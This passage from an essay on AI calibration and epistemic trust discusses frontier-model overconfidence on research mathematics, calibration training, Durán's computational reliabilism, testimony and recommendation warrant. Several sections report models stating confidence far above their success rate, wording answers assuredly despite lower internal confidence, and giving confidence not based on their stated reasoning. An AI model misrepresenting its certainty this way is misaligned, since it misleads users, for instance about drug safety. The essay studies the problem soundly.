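A frontier model was also far too confident about research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of solving in one or two sessions. It gave a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. On the other 87, the model's average stated probability was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, although several copies worked on the problems for almost three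 weeks.

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. Its probabilities were still useful for choosing which problems to try. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but this is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. Letting the model choose the problems probably increased the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Even if its forecasts were right on average, the problems with the highest forecasts would include many on which it had overestimated its chances. The study also can't show how accurate the model's forecasts below 50% would be.

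### Whether better calibration carries over to new tasks

Calibration training would be of limited use if it worked only on questions like those in the training. Finlay and colleagues trained their models on mathematics, then tested them on GPQA's science questions, trivia and SimpleQA. The table gives calibration errors before and after *CALIBER* training.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 30B before | 30B after |
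|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.137 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.248 | 0.025 |
| Trivia | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.298 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.887 | 0.399 |

The improvement carried over to every test, but in all but one case, a model's error on a new subject was at least about three times its error on mathematics. The exception was the larger model's error of 0.025 on GPQA, which is based on only 198 questions. On SimpleQA, where both models got about 5% of questions right, their stated confidence still differed from their success rate by 30 to 40 percentage points.

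How well the improvement carries over depends on the training method. When *CALIBER* swapped the two targets, so that the model learned its first figure from single answers and its second from the share of successful attempts, the smaller model did slightly better on mathematics, with an error of 0.024, but both models did worse on all three new subjects. The training method also matters for faithfulness. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues used 2,000 trivia questions, and their method brought both 8-billion-parameter models above 0.8 on all ten test sets. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of data left Qwen3 8B at 0.51 on average, slightly below where it started.

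Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their trivia-trained Llama model on two unfamiliar sets of multiple-choice questions. On common-sense questions, its calibration error was 0.29, no better than before the training. The probe, which had been the best-calibrated method on trivia, did worse, with an error of 0.48.

On medical exam questions, the training cut the calibration error from 0.45 to 0.11. The AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, compared with 0.86 on trivia. The model was much less overconfident about medicine, but its confidence still did not separate its right medical answers from its wrong ones well.

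## When a user may rely on an AI system's stated confidence

Suppose a developer trains a system until its confidence on drug questions matches its success rate. The system then tells the user that her two drugs are safe together and that it is 90% sure. She sees the same words and the same number that a badly calibrated system would have shown her. Whether she may rely on them depends on which of these facts she needs:

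- The system is reliable, so that about 90% of its answers to such questions are right when it states 90%.
- Someone has shown that it is reliable, for instance by testing it on questions with known answers.
- The user has reason to believe that it is reliable.

A system can be reliable before anyone has tested it, and a hospital can test it without telling patients the result. A user can also have good reason to trust an unreliable system if a normally careful newspaper has misreported a test of it.

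### Showing how the answer came about

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, opposes a common view that he calls transparency. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output when someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm produced it, and she has reasons to believe that the algorithm really produced it that way. One of his examples is LIME, a program that explains another program's prediction for a single case. If an algorithm predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and a headache counted for the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

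Transparency requires the user to have reasons to accept the explanation, which reliabilism does not. But transparency does not require anyone to show that the system is usually right. A palm reader can openly explain how he infers an early death from a short lifeline, even if his predictions are usually wrong.

Explanations are better at exposing bad grounds than at establishing good ones. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, mentions a well-known program for telling huskies from wolves that relied on the snow in the background. Anyone who learns this has a good reason to distrust the program. Durán also reports that the philosopher Paul Humphreys thought computational science must give up on transparency because no human can examine every step of a large computation the way a mathematician can check every step of a proof.

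A language model's stated confidence may have little to do with its written reasoning, even though that reasoning seems to offer an easier kind of transparency. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this in vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, by varying parts of what the model had written before its confidence scores. In one model with 8 billion parameters, the confidence in what it had seen hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% after training meant to improve calibration. A stable score is not always a fault, because some changes to the reasoning should make no difference. But a user who reads a sound argument followed by "90%" can't assume that the 90% is based on the argument.

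A system can also quote a source, such as the manufacturer's leaflet. If the user looks it up, the leaflet gives her support that does not depend on how the model works, and the system's stated confidence of 90% matters much less.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán's alternative is *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that tends to produce true outputs. Durán adds that people must have designed, coded and maintained the algorithm using "reliability indicators", which are methods and practices that confer reliability on it. He sorts these indicators into three types.

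| Type of indicator | What it covers | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, tolerance of new conditions | Compare predictions with the medical records of similar patients, test on unfamiliar data, verify the code, see how the same method has done elsewhere |
| Scientific practice | The concepts, theories and expert knowledge built into the algorithm | Have specialists examine the definitions, data and settings, and compare them with established science |
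| Social construction of reliability | Whether the relevant communities accept the algorithm and its outputs | Repeat the results, run clinical trials, debate objections |

Durán illustrates all three with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Researchers used it to identify an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system's search method had a good record, and it drew on established science through a graph linking diseases, genes and drugs. Other doctors objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. The researchers largely accepted this, and further laboratory tests supported their view of the drug. The debate helped to establish which patients the recommendation was reliable for.

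Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang developed in 2016 to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. It achieved an AUROC of 0.954 on about 1,850 photos, which Durán misreads as meaning that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly. He argues that the program's verdicts would be unjustified however accurate it was, because it had no connection to any theory of crime.

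A reliabilist can reject the verdicts for a simpler reason. About 40% of the test photos showed people who were wanted or convicted. Suppose the program really did classify 95% of criminals and 95% of other people correctly. In a town where one person in a hundred is a criminal, only about 16% of the people it labelled as criminals would be criminals. The program could therefore do well on the test photos and still be unreliable where people wanted to use it. On this view, scientific theory matters because it helps people predict where a program with a good record will remain reliable.

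Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the US market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement. An accurate number can also mislead people about what it measures. One system rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct. The figures reflected differences in the care patients received, but doctors assumed that they compared patients who received the same care. A drug system's 90% would mislead in the same way if it came from patients whose doctors were monitoring them closely.

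Durán's definition is unclear about cases where a system is reliable but lacks the indicators, or has the indicators but is unreliable. Suppose careless programmers build a drug system without following the right methods, but its answers turn out to be mostly true. It seems better to call this system reliable and to treat the indicators as evidence of reliability, which the system can have without that evidence. A user could then be justified without knowing about any indicators, but a hospital that wanted to find out whether the system was reliable would have to look for them.

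Durán also does not say how to weigh conflicting indicators, so his account does not settle what credence they support. To find out whether the system's stated confidence of 90% should be 85%, someone has to check its answers to similar questions against the correct answers.

### Errors that are rare but serious

Humphreys thought that some form of reliabilism might replace transparency, but in 2020 he argued that counting errors is not enough to judge reliability. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then makes one egregious misidentification. The error barely changes its success rate, but Humphreys thought it could be serious enough that we should stop calling the program reliable. Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4, but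 on Ariane 5 the horizontal velocity value became too large for the software to store.

A reliabilist can accept that a single error may be strong evidence about how a system works. Suppose a tester of a drug-information system has a credence of 0.9 that it has learned to tell similar drug names apart. If it has, it would confuse two such names once in 10,000 answers, and if it has not, once in 100. After one such confusion, her credence that it has learned to tell them apart should fall to about 0.08, although its measured accuracy has hardly changed.

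Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In the painkiller study described earlier, two models were right about equally often, but one approved a far larger share of the prohibited doses. How much harm an error would do affects what the user should do, even if her credence stays the same. If a dangerous combination would be 99 times as bad as the relief from her tablets would be good, she should take them only if her credence that they are safe is above 0.99. A stated confidence of 90% would not be enough, even if it were perfectly calibrated, so she should call a pharmacist.

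Durán replies that we need not stop believing an algorithm is reliable after a serious error, because the right response depends on the cause. If the cause was a random fault, we were just unlucky. We can check this by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If it makes the same serious error in independent runs, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

If the fault is systematic, Durán asks what was wrong with the reliability indicators. A face-recognition program may be reliable for bare faces but not for masked ones, so people should suspend their trust in it during a pandemic and resume it afterwards. If they used the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did by relying on accuracy alone, they should replace it once a better one is available. Sometimes no indicator covered the problem. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because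 her pets' prescriptions were in her name. In such cases, he relies on doctors and other experts to scrutinise the output and decide whether the system is still reliable.

Durán's test for bad luck does not suit language models well. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in twenty runs, a second run will probably not repeat it, but the one-in-twenty rate is a stable feature of the model. More generally, Durán explains how to revise our opinion of a system after a serious error, which gives little help to a user who wants to know beforehand whether the answer she has been given is seriously wrong. He concedes that his conditions probably won't cover every case, and that relying on experts is a partial return to human judgement. But he asks whether Humphreys is demanding absolute certainty, which no theory of justification can offer.

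### Stated confidence as testimony

Durán treats an algorithm as an instrument, but "I'm 90% sure" sounds more like something a person would say. Philosophers have long disagreed about when we may believe what others tell us. Hume held we need evidence that such reports are usually true. Thomas Reid thought we may trust what people say unless we have reason to doubt it, much as dogmatists say we may trust our eyes.

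In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research point out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on testimony. This is a good argument for trusting other people by default, but it does not show that we should also trust AI systems by default. Some philosophers deny that these systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate anything. If they are right, the systems' outputs may not be testimony in the ordinary sense. Marchal and colleagues do not try to settle this question and would base trust on properties that people can verify, such as demonstrated competence.

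Even if the user could start with default trust, she would lose it on learning how often models overstate their confidence, and would then need evidence about this particular system. Default trust therefore has the odd result that someone who knows nothing about AI may be entitled to rely on the 90%, while someone who has read the research is not.

At the other extreme, Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, argues that in high-stakes domains an AI system should assert or deny a claim only if it can provide a "certificate of entitlement" that the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined". He adapts the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought mathematicians may assert only what they can prove. Few claims about medicines have anything like a proof. The system could still tell the user it was 90% sure if a good calibration record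 counted as a certificate, but if only direct support for the individual answer counted, it would often have to withhold a number that could help her.

### Whether calibration is the wrong test

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that judging a spoken claim such as "I'm 95% sure" by its calibration is a category error. Calibration suits measurements, but a model that describes a picture is more like a witness. We expect a witness's words to fit what she saw, and her confidence to depend on the reasons she gives and to fall when she learns of a problem.

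The paper reports a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 pictures. The researchers added noise to the pictures, covered parts of them, challenged the model's answers in text, or pressured it without giving a reason. The model gave specific reasons based on what the pictures showed. But when the pictures were slightly degraded, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even though the evidence it cited was weaker.

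Thirty pictures are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to show how often it does. If a model did something in half of 30 cases, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%, and something it never did in 30 cases could still happen nearly 10% of the time. The test also covers only one model and one kind of task. However, an 8-billion-parameter model's confidence was also found to depend little on its reasoning, which suggests that Claude is not the only model with this problem.

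Checking calibration by group, here separately for clear and degraded pictures, can detect this failure, so the failure does not show that calibration is the wrong test. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of vision-language models on degraded images, recommends the AUROC for judging confidence that barely varies.

Neither measure tests whether the confidence depends on the stated reasons, which matters to a user who can check those reasons. Suppose the system says it is 90% sure that a user's two drugs are safe together and gives as its reason that neither affects the kidneys, but she knows that one of them does. If the 90% was based on that reason, she should disregard it. If it was based on something else, it may still be worth something, but she can't tell which is the case. So the paper identifies a real requirement, but the system must also be calibrated. A witness who responds sensibly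 to every challenge is still a poor guide if she is wrong half the time when she says she is 90% sure.

### Calibrated numbers behind assured prose

A model can also have well-calibrated confidence that the user never sees. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, but words every answer as "The answer is X." A user who believes every answer will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling attributes this overconfident wording to training on human feedback, because raters tend to prefer fluent and confident answers.

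As a remedy, DeVilling proposes measuring the ratio of how confident the wording sounds to how well the evidence supports the claim. Developers should aim for a ratio near 1. The proposal is conceptual and offers no new data, and DeVilling admits that measuring the support is an unsolved problem. But we can measure something close to DeVilling's concern by asking readers how sure they are after reading an answer, then comparing their confidence with the model's success rate.

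In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants did not see the model's own probabilities. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. When the models explained their answers in their usual way, participants overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

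The researchers also had the models write explanations worded to express low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at judging the model's accuracy and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The study may exaggerate how much people overestimate chatbots in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People who had found chatbots usually correct would expect a higher score. The models are also old, and the participants read words rather than percentages. But if length and tone change how much people trust an answer, a user who reads "90%" after three assured paragraphs may end up more than 90% confident.

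Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worry that people stop evaluating answers at all. They use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces judgement, so people feel they know something they haven't assessed. A chatbot gives its users one answer, whereas a search engine gives them several documents to compare.

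They also argue that nothing in a language model's algorithm distinguishes true continuations from false ones. The probe results described earlier count against this, since they predicted fairly well which trivia answers were right. Their worry about users does not depend on that claim, because someone who never checks an answer against anything else is unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

### Recommendations with no known right answer

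Whether two drugs interact is a factual question, even if the answer is hard to find. But there may be no single right answer about whether the user should switch to a weaker painkiller with fewer side effects, because that depends partly on what she cares about. If there isn't one, nobody can count how often such recommendations are right, so the AI system's stated confidence in them can't be calibrated.

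Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging a recommendation by how widely it remains supported when the situation changes. They cannot observe this support directly, so they test whether a model choosing between two options keeps the same preference:

1. Ask the same question several times.
2. Change something that should not matter, such as the order of the options.
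3. Make the situation more specific, for example by adding that the user is 70.
4. Move to a broader or related situation, such as a different kind of pain.

A recommendation has "no warrant" if the preference changes in either of the first two tests, "conditional warrant" if it first changes in the third, and "basic warrant" if it first changes in the fourth. A recommendation that passes all four tests has "strong warrant".

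Vardi and Sedoc checked the method on 40 questions that experts had sorted into these categories or checked beforehand. For all six models tested, the average result never fell from one expert category to the next higher one, and a statistical test supported the expected trend for five of them. On another 100 questions, independent people also agreed more with recommendations that had stronger warrant. This held for all seven models tested and was statistically significant for six. The categories helped predict that agreement even after the researchers controlled for the models' stated confidence.

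People can agree and still be wrong, and the tests measure only the model's own behaviour. A system that always favoured the newer drug would get "strong warrant" for every such recommendation. GPT-5.6-terra, which gave consistent but often wrong answers about painkillers, would usually have passed the first test. Still, these tests are better than Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge, because the model can fail them. Advice that passes may still be bad, but a user should not rely on advice that reverses when she swaps the order of the options.

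The categories also measure how widely advice applies, which can differ from how good it is for one person. For example, advice to avoid ibuprofen may be excellent for a user with a stomach ulcer, but the advice gets only "basic warrant" if the model rightly changes it for people without ulcers.

### What the user would need

The table compares what each position requires before the user may believe the system's answer about her two drugs. "Simple reliabilism" here means the version based on the source's reliability.

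| Position | Must the system be reliable? | Must anyone have shown something? | What must the user have? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reliabilism | Yes | No | No reason to think it unreliable |
| Computational reliabilism | Yes | Its makers must have used reliability indicators | Nothing further, by Durán's definition |
| Transparency | No | Yes, how the system produced the answer | Reasons to believe that explanation |
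| Default trust in testimony | No | No | No reason to doubt the answer |
| Independent reasons for testimony | No | Not strictly, but her reasons will usually come from someone's test | Reasons to think the system reliable |
| Jülich's certificate | No | Yes, what entitles the system to its claim | Access to the certificate |

When confidence comes in degrees, the user's reasons to think the system reliable can be stronger or weaker. Suppose she is 60% confident that the system is right 90% of the time when it gives such answers, and thinks that if it isn't that reliable, it is right 60% of the time. Her credence that the drugs are safe together should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If she then learns that a hospital tested the system on hundreds of drug questions and found it well calibrated, her confidence that it is right 90% of the time might rise to 95%, which should raise her credence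 that the drugs are safe together to 0.885.

Before she hears about the test, she has seen no evidence that favours 0.9 over 0.78. A reliabilist who looks only at the system would still say that 0.9 is the right credence in both cases, since that is how often such answers are right. Her reason for moving closer to 0.9 doesn't have to be certain, and she doesn't have to have run the test herself. A pharmacist's word or a published test by someone independent of the developer could be enough, if the test covered drug questions and the version of the model she is using. If she has only the number on her screen, the best guide is how similar models have done on similar questions, and on hard questions they have usually been right less often than their stated confidence implied.
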